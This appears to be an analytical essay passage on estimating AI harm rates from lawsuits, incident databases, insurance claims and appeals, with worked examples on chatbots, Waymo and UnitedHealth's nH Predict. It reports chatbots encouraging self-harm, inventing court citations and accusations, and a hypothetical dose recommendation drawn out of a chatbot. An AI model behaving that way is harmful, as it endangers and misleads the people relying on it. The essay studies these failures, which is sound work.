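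Harms spread over many people are harder to count. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record it as one incident or as one per family, and nobody knows exactly when the harm began. The current guide also lets editors record a whole campaign, such as a series of scams, and one notable event within it separately.

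One incident in the database can therefore represent a single death or thousands of conversations. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 12 incidents there from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Six concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three were broader accounts, including one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers' software estimated that the 12 incidents covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two of the broader accounts.

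### The OECD monitor and the MIT tracker

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated alternative. A news service groups articles into events, and language models decide which events are incidents or hazards, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that articles published later are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

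Lawsuits can produce news for years, so the OECD monitor can mistakenly record one death as several incidents. Setzer's death appears in at least three records: *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024), *14-Year-Old’s Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024) and *AI Chatbot Incident Spurs Calls for App Store Accountability* (2025). The monitor also logged a congressional hearing at which the parents of two dead teenagers testified, in *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025). Unrelated deaths can also be merged into one record. *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* (2025) combines a murder-suicide in Connecticut with a teenager's suicide.

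The automated labels can also be wrong about what a court decided. The third record of Setzer's death includes an explanation that the decision to let his mother's suit proceed "confirms the AI system's role in the harm", but Judge Conway made no such finding. A researcher who relied on the label would treat untested allegations as proven.

Duplicates and broader accounts can inflate a count of individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 OECD records from 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm, but only three individual cases remained after they removed these records.

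MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, classifies them by type of risk, and scores the severity of the harm in ten categories. This makes the incidents easier to sort. But because the incidents are the same, MIT's totals can't independently confirm the database's, and a severity score for an alleged harm is no more reliable than the allegation.

### How many incidents rest on lawsuits

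No published study appears to have measured what share of incidents came to light through lawsuits. The closest is *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026), which compared the subjects of 559 US federal court opinions involving AI with those in the AI Incident Database. It found large gaps between the harms people document and the harms courts discuss.

Only 38 of the 559 opinions were mainly about harmful conduct, such as negligence. Another 217 concerned the use of AI in court proceedings, and 135 concerned intellectual property. These are counts of opinions, not suits. A case that settles early may never produce a written opinion, and the search left out state courts, where many of the suits against OpenAI are.

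Researchers who don't know how much incidents and lawsuits overlap can count the same event twice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes an index for insurers that includes incidents from the database and lawsuits involving generative AI. A death like Setzer's could enter the index once as an incident and again as a lawsuit.

Measuring the overlap would not be difficult. Researchers could draw 300 incidents at random and have two people, working separately, answer three questions about each one:

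- Did anyone sue over the event?
- Did the first public report appear before the suit or because of it?
- Does the account of what the AI system did rest only on the complaint?

The coders would have to check dates, because editors may attach a complaint to an incident that was already well known. If 60 of the 300 incidents had become known through a lawsuit, the estimate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Repeating this for each year would show how much of the growth in incidents came from litigation.

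### Stimulated reporting in drug safety

*Stimulated reporting* is a rise in reports caused by publicity or litigation rather than by more harm. Researchers have measured it for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients, drug companies and lawyers, who don't have to prove that the drug caused the problem.

Lawyers can submit most of the reports on a particular drug. *Alleged Isotretinoin-Associated Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis, 2013) examined 2,214 reports from 2003 to 2011 that linked isotretinoin, an acne drug, to bowel disease, a link alleged in many lawsuits. Lawyers had submitted 1,944 of these reports, or 87.8%, compared with 3.6% of the reports about all drugs. Doctors had submitted 132 of the isotretinoin reports.

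The FDA's public data include the reporter's occupation, so analysts can remove the lawyers' reports and recalculate. For isotretinoin, that leaves 270 reports, about an eighth of the original number. Analysts can also look for duplicates and check whether a surge contains mostly old injuries, which would suggest that something had prompted people to report them.

Removing lawyers' reports can exclude real injuries, since some of their clients may have been harmed by the drug. It can also miss reports prompted by litigation, because a patient who sees a law firm's advertisement and contacts the FDA directly is counted as a consumer. The isotretinoin figures show that litigation produced most of the reports, but they can't establish whether the drug causes bowel disease.

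Publicity doesn't always increase reporting. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) studied 100 drugs about which the FDA had issued safety alerts. They compared reporting before and after each alert, and before and after a "sham" date with no alert. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham dates. An official warning alone therefore seems to do little to increase reporting, though reports did surge for a few drugs. A lawsuit may have a stronger effect because lawyers look for clients and have reasons to document those clients' injuries.

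The same checks would work for AI. Incident databases have no occupation code for lawyers, but researchers could calculate the yearly totals with and without the incidents that first became public through a complaint. They could also check when the incidents happened. If a database adds 30 incidents after a famous verdict in March, but 25 of them happened before March, the verdict probably increased reporting rather than harm.

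### Why more reported cases may not mean more failures

The AI Incident Database had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to the security firm RockCyber, which took the figures from the 2026 AI Index. That is a rise of 55%, but over the same period more people used AI, the models changed, reporters paid more attention to AI harms, and lawyers began to bring chatbot suits in groups. The count also depends on editors' capacity. RockCyber notes that a dip in 2022 came from limits on collection, not a real fall in incidents.

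Reports of people deliberately misusing AI, especially for scams and disinformation, have grown the most, rising eightfold since 2022, according to TIME. A program that makes a convincing fake video for a scammer may be working as designed, so much of the growth in reports may have little to do with how often models fail.

The OECD (2026) reports that the number of incidents in its monitor has risen, but their share of all AI news events has stayed about the same. This suggests that news coverage explains much of the rise. It doesn't show that AI fails at a stable rate, because the number of news events doesn't measure how often people are exposed to AI systems. If reporters wrote twice as many stories about AI investments, the share would fall even if the systems were just as dangerous as before.

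An invented example shows how reported cases can double while the failure rate halves.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 100 million | 200 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms, at 1 per 100 failures | 100 | 100 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reported cases | 10 | 20 |

The system became half as likely to cause harm in each conversation, but people used it twice as much, so the number of harms stayed the same. Reported cases doubled only because a well-publicised lawsuit led more victims to come forward. If public interest later faded and the share of harms reported fell back to 10%, the count would drop to 10, and the company might wrongly claim that it had made its product safer.

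Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data on chatbots and self-harm. From 2024 to 2025, incidents on this topic rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's records. They estimated that relevant US conversations tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. Bad answers rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the estimated failure rate fell from 60% to 33%.

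Those failure rates are almost certainly too high, because Mengesha and colleagues based them on OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult conversations. The downward trend is more believable, since the same exaggeration affects both years. But it depends on assuming that other companies' chatbots improved as ChatGPT did and the share of users who discuss suicide stayed constant. Allowing for some of the uncertainty, the researchers put a 59% probability on use rising while the failure rate fell, and about 10% on both rising. In the remaining 32% of their simulations, at least one of the trends was too small to classify.

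Waves of lawsuits also change the totals for past years. The seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 concerned harms that had already happened. If a family sues in 2027 over a death in 2025, an editor following the guide would add the incident to the 2025 total. The latest year's total is therefore likely to be the least complete, and it may keep growing long after the year ends. Researchers can allow for this by comparing yearly totals after the same delay, such as the 2024 total as of December 2025 with the 2025 total as of December 2026.

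### Court filings with invented citations

Chatbots sometimes cite court cases that don't exist, and some lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted these citations to judges. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the best-known database of such cases. It had about 490 by October 2025 and has grown since. Yu and Hutson classified 217 federal opinions as concerning AI in court proceedings, and most of these involve parties who submitted AI-generated documents.

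Citations invented by AI can reach the public record without an injured victim or a lawyer willing to sue. A judge or opposing lawyer looks up the citation and finds nothing, which is far better evidence of a failure than an untested complaint. Even Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors, and Atherton and McGregor use that incident in their example of a good incident title.

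An invented case stays hidden if nobody looks it up, and a lawyer who finds one before filing has no reason to tell anyone. The AI Incident Database normally excludes errors caught in a private draft. Charlotin's count could therefore rise because chatbots invent more cases, because more people use them to write legal documents, because users check less carefully, or because courts check more.

Measured error rates have not risen along with the number of recorded cases. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's answers, with web search on, were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that the specialised legal tools tested in 2024 gave false or poorly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of legal questions. These results include misread cases as well as invented ones, and many of the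 questions were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't measure how often real court filings contain fake citations.

Researchers could directly measure how often court filings cite nonexistent cases, because courts keep filings whether or not anyone has found a mistake in them. They could draw a random sample, look up every citation and count the filings with invented cases. Repeating this each year would separate a change in the number of bad filings from a change in how often courts notice them. To learn how often chatbots invent cases, researchers would also need to know which filings people wrote with AI and how many errors they corrected before filing.

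## How to estimate rates from claims and how much weight to give a case

Insurance claims against driverless cars come much closer to giving a failure rate than lawsuits over chatbots do. The robotaxi company Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven without a human driver, and people routinely make insurance claims after a crash.

### Claims against driverless cars

Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues analysed liability claims (demands from other people who blamed the car for their losses) over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* gives the number of claims and the number that human drivers would probably have had over the same distance.

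| | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Range allowing for chance (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

The last column treats the human figures as exact and allows only for chance variation in Waymo's counts. Even at the bottom of both ranges, Waymo's cars did far better than human drivers.

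Waymo's claim rate can be compared with that of human drivers because Waymo records its mileage and a liability insurer sees nearly all claims, including those that never become lawsuits. The human baseline also comes from insurance claims, more than 500,000 of them over 200 billion miles. In the formula for expected suits, dividing claims by exposures gives *f* × *h* × *c* + *u*. If people hit by a Waymo and people hit by a human driver are equally likely to claim, and unfounded claims are rare, the claiming rate *c* cancels out when one rate is divided by the other. Di Lillo and colleagues therefore didn't need to know it. Police reports would be a weaker basis for the comparison because people report crashes to insurers more often and under more consistent standards, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

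But people may not be equally likely to claim against Waymo and against human drivers. Some may be more eager to claim against a rich company whose cars record everything, which would make Waymo look worse than it is, while others may not know how to claim against a car with no driver, which would make Waymo look better. For unequal claiming to explain the whole difference, people hurt by a Waymo would have to be 13 times less likely to claim than people hurt by a human driver, and people whose property was damaged would have to be almost nine times less likely. Differences that large seem implausible for ordinary car crashes.

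Waymo helped write the study and had an interest in the result. Both injury claims were still open when it was published, and people sometimes claim years after an injury. Three more injury claims would lower the reduction from 92% to 81%. The human baseline also relies on estimates of how far insured people drive each year, which *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticised in an earlier Waymo and Swiss Re study. If people drove 20% further than Swiss Re estimated, human drivers would be expected to have about 22 injury claims instead of 26, which would hardly change the conclusion.

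Liability claims also leave out most crashes that someone else caused, so studies that count crashes regardless of fault should find a smaller difference. According to Safe Home Alabama (2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

The claims figures are getting old. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, but its comparison of claims still relied on the 25.3-million-mile study. If injury claims had continued at the same rate, there would have been about 16 in 200 million miles, against about 206 expected from human drivers, and the range for the reduction would narrow to between 87% and 96%.

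### Dividing by the claiming rate

Chatbots have no human baseline of this kind, so anyone who wants to work back from suits to harms needs a figure for the claiming rate. The calculation is simple:

**harms = genuine suits ÷ c**

Twenty genuine suits imply 200 harms if people claim for 10% of harms, and 20,000 if they claim for 0.1%. Chance adds much less uncertainty than this hundredfold difference in the claiming rate, *c*. A system that produces 20 suits in one year might average from about 12 to 31 a year over the long run. A researcher who has no measurement of *c* should publish the whole range of estimates instead of picking a claiming rate that seems reasonable.

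A claim is "genuine" if a failure caused the harm. In the New York hospital sample, 8 of the 47 claims matched a negligent injury. If the same share of chatbot suits were genuine, that would be three or four of the 20, and the estimates would fall to about a sixth of the figures above. Nobody knows the share for chatbots, and it may be quite different.

Using a single claiming rate can also mislead when some harms are much more likely than others to lead to a claim. Suppose 18 of the 20 suits concern deaths and two concern minor injuries. If families claim for 5% of deaths, the 18 suits imply 360 deaths. If people claim for 0.1% of minor injuries, the other two suits imply 2,000 minor injuries. The total is 2,360 harms, but applying the 5% rate to all 20 suits would give only 400. The two minor-injury suits account for most of the estimated harms. They also account for most of the uncertainty,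 because one more or one fewer such suit would change the total by 1,000.

### What it means when nobody has sued

If nobody has sued over a system, dividing the number of suits by the claiming rate gives zero harms, which is too optimistic. But we can still work out how many harms could have happened without producing a suit.

Suppose each harm independently has a chance *c* of leading to a suit. The chance that *N* harms produce no suits is (1 − *c*) raised to the power *N*, which falls to 5% when *N* is about 3 ÷ *c*. With more harms than that, at least one suit would have been very likely, so if there are no suits, the upper limit on the number of harms is about 3 ÷ *c* at 95% confidence. At a claiming rate of 1.53%, the New York figure for negligent hospital injuries, the limit is 3 ÷ 0.0153, or almost 200 harms.

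| Claiming rate | Harms implied by 20 genuine suits | Most harms compatible with no suits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 30 |
| 1.53% | about 1,300 | almost 200 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 3,000 |

The limit is more reassuring when more people have used the system. If a chatbot has had 100 million conversations, 200 harms would be two per million conversations. If a hospital has tried out a system on 10,000 patients, 200 harms would be one patient in 50, so the absence of lawsuits is very weak evidence that the system is safe.

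Waymo's first study with Swiss Re (Waymo, 2023) reported no injury claims in 3.8 million driverless miles, which Insurance Journal described as a 100% reduction. But zero claims are compatible with a long-run average of up to three over that distance. At the human rate in the later study, human drivers would have had about four, so the true reduction could have been as small as 23%. The later study found two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, which showed that Waymo's rate was low but not zero. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) had already noted that "zero or low event counts only provide performance bounds".

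The limit also holds only if victims have had time to sue. If victims file only a fifth of their eventual claims in the first year, the claiming rate is about 0.3% instead of 1.53%, and the limit rises from almost 200 harms to almost 1,000. If something prevents everyone from suing, the claiming rate is zero and there is no limit. For example, if wrong film dates cause losses too small to interest a lawyer, a year without lawsuits over them isn't evidence that chatbots get film dates right.

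### The 90% error rate alleged against UnitedHealth

A widely repeated figure for AI error comes from a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient leaving hospital with records of six million others and predicts how much more care the patient will need. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a "90% error rate" and still used it to cut off care for elderly people on Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of Medicare. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims.

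The 90% is the share of *challenged* denials that were reversed, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, so it doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong. The complaint alleges this "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use when they think something is true but can't yet prove it.

The complaint's two numbers barely narrow down the error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. The error rate is 0.18% if every unappealed denial was correct and 99.98% if every one was wrong. In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, the error rate lies between *a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*), where 1 − *a* is the share that nobody appealed.

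Another problem with the 0.2% is that it comes from a different kind of insurance. The complaint's footnote cites *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, a study by the health policy research group KFF. It covers plans that people buy through the government's HealthCare.gov website. According to AIS Health's *ACA Marketplace Plans Deny Over 16% of In-Network Claims in 2021* (2023), customers of those plans appealed 90,599 of more than 48 million denials, and insurers upheld 59% of the appealed denials. The customers behind the 0.2% therefore won about 41% of their appeals, not 90%.

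Better figures are now available for Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment. The inspector general of the US health department studied requests for skilled nursing facility admission, which is closer to the care at issue in the lawsuit. PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care, summarises the results.

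| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint's figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2021 | 0.2% | 41% | 0.08% | 99.9% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The allegation that patients win about 90% of appeals is believable. The American Hospital Association reports that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials for nursing facility admissions. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) puts UnitedHealthcare's rate at 99.7%. But the 0.2% appeal rate looks far too low for these patients, and even the better data leave the error rate very uncertain.

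The lower limits also assume that appeals reach the right answer. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial because the original request lacked documents, so the denial may have been reasonable at the time. Appeals can also fail when they should succeed. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 and recovering from a broken leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after 19 days and rejected his family's appeal. His denial would therefore count as correct under the lawsuit's own statistic.

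We can lower the upper limit by also assuming that patients are more likely to appeal when a denial is clearly wrong. The denials that nobody appealed should then contain a smaller share of errors than those that were appealed, so the overall error rate can't exceed the share of appeals that patients win. This makes 90% the highest error rate compatible with the complaint's figures, not the best estimate. The assumption could fail if the patients with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal, which is roughly what the complaint alleges.

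Experts can also review the denials directly. In an earlier review of Medicare Advantage, the inspector general's experts judged that insurers had been wrong in 13% of the denied requests for approval and 18% of the denied payment claims they examined, according to APTA (2022), a physical therapists' association. The 13% is far below the 80% or more of appeals that patients win, so patients and doctors seem to appeal mainly when they have a good case. The review is only a rough guide to nH Predict because it covered many insurers and all kinds of care.

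The choice of denominator matters here as well. Insurers denied 7.7% of requests in 2024, so if between 9.3% and 97.8% of those denials were wrong, wrongful denials made up between 0.7% and 7.5% of all decisions. This range is much narrower because it includes the requests that insurers approved in full. (It ignores any requests they should have refused.)

These figures cover decisions by people as well as tools, so none of them isolates the software. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage, according to Healthcare Dive. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, also denies the allegations about error and appeal rates.

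The case may eventually produce better evidence. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. If experts reviewed 400 randomly chosen denials that nobody had appealed, they could estimate the error rate for such denials to within about 5 percentage points. To link any errors to the tool, they would also need to know what it recommended in each case. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

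### Estimating hidden cases from overlapping lists

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two incomplete lists, a method ecologists call capture-recapture. Cheng (2018), in *Selected Legal Applications for Bayesian Methods*, explains it with a researcher who catches ten fish in a pond, tags them, lets them go and catches ten more the next day. The pond probably holds few other fish if all ten in the second catch have tags, and many if none do.

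Suppose list A has 60 cases of AI harm, list B has 40, and 12 cases are on both. List A then includes 12 of the 40 cases on list B, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all cases, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200. The two lists together contain 88 cases, so 112 are on neither list. With an overlap this small, chance alone could easily move the estimate of the total by 40%.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Suppose the editors of list B read list A and copy 12 cases they had missed. List B now has 52 cases, 24 of which are also on A, and the estimated total falls from 200 to 130. If they copy everything on list A, the estimate falls to 88, which is the number of cases that appear on at least one list. The researcher would conclude that no cases were hidden, although 112 would still be missing from both lists.

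Lists of AI harms violate the assumption of independence, because incident databases draw on news stories about lawsuits. Estimating the number of hidden harms from the overlap between a list of lawsuits and the AI Incident Database would therefore probably give too low a figure. If one list covered only American lawsuits and the other mostly European news, they would overlap very little, and the estimate would be too high.

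Some harms can't appear on either list. Cheng compares them to fish that dislike the bait and never get caught. A user who follows bad medical advice and never connects it with a later illness will not appear in court records or the news, so comparing the two won't reveal that person. Coroners' files and a company's own safety logs might make a better pair, because neither depends on somebody deciding to sue, but researchers would need permission to match them.

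Cheng used a more elaborate version of the method on court rulings that legal databases miss. The rulings decided whether an expert on false confessions could testify for a criminal defendant. Cheng suspected that judges were more likely to write an opinion when they refused to allow the testimony, since refusing could ruin the defence. Appeals would add to the bias, because a defendant who wins with the expert's help has no reason to appeal and the prosecution generally can't.

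Cheng collected 136 opinions from six legal databases. Trial judges had let the expert testify in 16.3% of the cases they covered. After Cheng used the overlaps between the databases to correct for missing cases, the estimate rose to 28.1%, with a 95% interval from 10.0% to 79.4%. That interval includes the uncorrected figure, so we can't be certain from these data that the databases were biased. The method did better on simulated cases in which judges let the expert testify a third of the time. With strong bias, the uncorrected rate was 13.7% and the corrected rate was 34.6%.

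In Cheng's study, many opinions appeared in several databases because courts had officially published them, and the model allowed for this. But Cheng warns against adding lists that lawyers or experts compile to support one side. A defence lawyer's list of rulings that admitted the expert would contain many cases missing from the other databases, so the model would give a high estimate of how many such rulings were hidden. A long enough list could produce almost any estimate. The same would happen if researchers studying chatbots added a plaintiffs' law firm's list of its clients.

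### Comparing two models by their lawsuits

Comparing two models' failure rates is easier than estimating either one if both have the same claiming rate, because the unknown claiming rate then cancels out. The Waymo study had this advantage. If the claiming rates differ, the comparison can rank the models in the wrong order, as in this invented example.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 100 million |
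| Genuine suits | 40 | 10 |
| Suits per 100 million conversations | 4 | 10 |
| Claiming rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Harms | 8,000 | 500 |
| Harms per million conversations | 8 | 5 |

Chatbot A has more suits in total, B has more suits per conversation, and A does more harm per conversation. A researcher who divided suits by conversations but didn't know the claiming rates would wrongly conclude that A was safer. A still might not fail more often than B, since its users may ask about more dangerous things.

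A 2.5-fold difference in claiming rates is enough to reverse a ranking like this one. Appeal rates differ by much more between some health insurers. KFF found that patients appealed 1.6% of denials by Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans and 19.9% of those by CVS Health's. If each insurer had wrongly denied 10,000 requests and patients had appealed those denials at these rates, Kaiser would have faced 160 appeals and CVS Health 1,990. Anyone who judged the insurers by their number of appeals would think CVS Health was about 12 times as bad.

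Chatbot makers probably differ in similar ways, since some are much richer than others and not all use arbitration clauses. Comparing two versions of the same company's chatbot is fairer, because the defendant, the terms of use and many of the users are the same. But people have had longer to sue over the older version. A researcher could correct for this by counting only suits filed within, say, a year of each harm, though publicity could still make people more likely to sue over the newer version.

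Researchers can also compare the kinds of failure without knowing how often each system fails. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless cars, using crash reports that companies must file with the US government. Comparing the mix of crashes doesn't require mileage data, so the study can include every company that files, but it can't measure crash rates. A similar study of lawsuits might find that medical advice features in a larger share of the suits against one chatbot than against another. That could help engineers decide what to test, though lawyers who specialise in medical cases could produce the same pattern.

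### What one well-documented case can show

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It multiplies the starting odds that a statement is true by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. The same case can have a very large likelihood ratio for one statement and a ratio close to 1, which barely changes the odds, for another.

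Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot can be led into recommending a fatal dose of a common drug. Then a court file appears containing a complete conversation, confirmed by the company's own logs, in which the chatbot does that. If the failure is possible, the researcher might put the chance of such a file appearing at 20%. If it isn't possible, the file would have to be a forgery or a mistake, and the chance of that is perhaps 0.1%. Dividing 20% by 0.1% gives a likelihood ratio of 200, which raises the researcher's estimate from 10% to 96%.

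A complaint alone would be much weaker evidence. If lawyers would make the allegation 20% of the time when the failure is possible and 10% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 2, which raises a 10% prior probability that the failure is possible to about 18%.

A full record can also show how a failure happens, for example that the chatbot refused at first but complied after 50 messages, or that the user's earlier remark about being a nurse changed its answers. Researchers can then rerun the conversation. If 30 of 1,000 reruns on the same model produce dangerous answers, the failure rate in that situation is about 3%. If the dangerous answers stop when researchers remove the remark about nursing, the remark was probably part of the cause.

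The same record is nearly useless for estimating how often the failure happens in ordinary use. Suppose the chatbot has 100 million relevant conversations a year, and the researcher thinks it equally likely that it fails in one out of every 10,000 (10,000 failures a year) or one out of every million (100 failures a year). If 3% of failures end in a well-documented case, at least one such case is almost certain at the higher rate and 95% likely at the lower rate. Learning that one exists therefore raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to only 51%.

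If we knew that 3% of failures were documented, we could use the number of cases to tell a high failure rate from a low one, because 10,000 failures would produce about 300 cases and 100 failures about three. In practice nobody knows that percentage, so three cases could come from 100 failures with 3% documented or from 10,000 failures with 0.03% documented.

A case is fair evidence of how bad a failure can be. If a court file shows that a chatbot's advice led to a death, engineers should treat that kind of advice as potentially lethal, even if there is only one such case. Court files are poor evidence of how bad the typical failure is, because severe harms can be overrepresented in them. Suppose 1% of harms are deaths, families sue over 5% of deaths, and people sue over 0.05% of other harms. About half of all suits would then concern a death.

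Cases are also weak evidence about which models fail more often and whether failures are becoming more common. Wider use, a rich defendant or publicity that encourages people to report harm can lead to new suits as easily as more frequent failures can. The likelihood ratios for these questions are therefore close to 1 unless the researcher has separate information about how much each model is used and how often people who are harmed make claims.

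### How to code a case

A researcher who collects cases can record five things about each one before using it as evidence:

1. **Stage reached.** Note whether the case is a complaint, a settlement, a ruling on a point of law or a verdict after evidence, and what the court actually decided about the system.
2. **Quality of evidence.** Note whether there is a complete log, a set of excerpts or only a description, and whether the other side accepts it as authentic. Good evidence can come from a case that the plaintiff lost.
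3. **Model version.** Record which model was involved and when, and whether it is still available for testing. If the record doesn't identify the model, say so instead of assuming it was the latest one.
4. **Independence.** Look for other cases that share the same victim, event, lawyers or source documents.
5. **Known exposure.** Write down how many conversations, decisions or miles the case came from, if anyone knows, and whether the count covers the same model and period.

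Here is how three of the cases might look.

| | Mark Walters' defamation suit | One of the seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025 | The two Waymo injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Summary judgment for OpenAI | Complaint | Open insurance claims |
| Evidence | Transcript that nobody disputed | Excerpts chosen by the plaintiff's lawyers | Descriptions in the study |
| Version | ChatGPT as of 2023 | GPT-4o | Not separated in the totals |
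| Independence | One person's suit | Same law firms and same alleged flaw as six others | Two claims from one company's fleet |
| Exposure | Unknown | Unknown for comparable conversations | 25.3 million miles |

The five entries should be kept separate, because a single score could hide what each case is useful for. Walters' suit is excellent evidence that ChatGPT could invent an accusation, although OpenAI won and nobody knows the exposure. The Waymo claims contribute to a good estimate of a rate, although neither had been resolved. If the entries were added up, both cases could score somewhere in the middle despite these differences.

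Independence matters most when several cases seem to confirm each other. If seven complaints each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and are independent, their combined ratio is 128, which would raise a 10% belief to 93%. If all seven repeat one law firm's theory and add no evidence of their own, the combined ratio is still 2 and the belief rises only to 18%. Most groups of suits fall in between, because each suit has its own victim and conversations. Once the full logs are available, researchers can judge those conversations separately, and may find that each of the seven suits provides good evidence even if one firm filed them all.

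### Whether discounting lawsuits favours companies

Critics of the companies could fairly object that if researchers give lawsuits little weight because the denominator is missing, a company can benefit from keeping it secret. The companies have the conversation logs, the user counts and their own test results, while injured people often have only their own case. Injured people would have to prove a rate that only the defendant can calculate.

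A company can't use the missing data as evidence of safety either. Twenty suits could come from 200 harms or from 20,000, so a company that points to how few people have sued is making the same mistake as a critic who treats each new suit as proof of a growing danger. Similarly, the nursing facility figures don't establish that most denials are wrong, but they don't rule it out. The inspector general wrote that so many reversals raise "concerns about denials that were not appealed", according to AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*.

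Many decisions don't require a failure rate. One well-documented conversation in which a chatbot recommends a fatal dose is enough reason to fix the problem, and a court can compensate the victim without knowing how many others there were. The case deserves less weight when someone uses it to argue that the failure is common, that it is becoming more common, or that a rival's chatbot is safer.

A regulator could plan for the higher end of the range until a company provides data that bring it down. That would give companies a reason to disclose, and it may be sensible when the possible harm is severe. But the regulator shouldn't present the higher figure as its best estimate, because the rule is about who should bear the risk of not knowing the true rate. A company's refusal to publish logs is only weak evidence of a high failure rate, since it may be protecting its users' privacy.

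The better remedy is to get the missing numbers. Medicare Advantage insurers have to tell the government how many requests they decide, how many they deny, how many denials patients appeal and how those appeals end. KFF could calculate each large insurer's appeal rate only because of that rule. The data still don't show which kinds of care insurers deny most often, but the government began a pilot programme in 2026 to collect more detail and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

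*Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that studies of driverless-car crash rates cover only the companies that publish their mileage. Waymo does, so outsiders can check its safety claims. A competitor that keeps its mileage private may be just as safe, but outsiders have no way to confirm it. Chatbot makers could publish comparable figures, such as the number of conversations about suicide or medication for each model and the share of a random sample that independent clinicians judged unsafe. If they won't, a court-ordered sample of logs can supply some of the same information.
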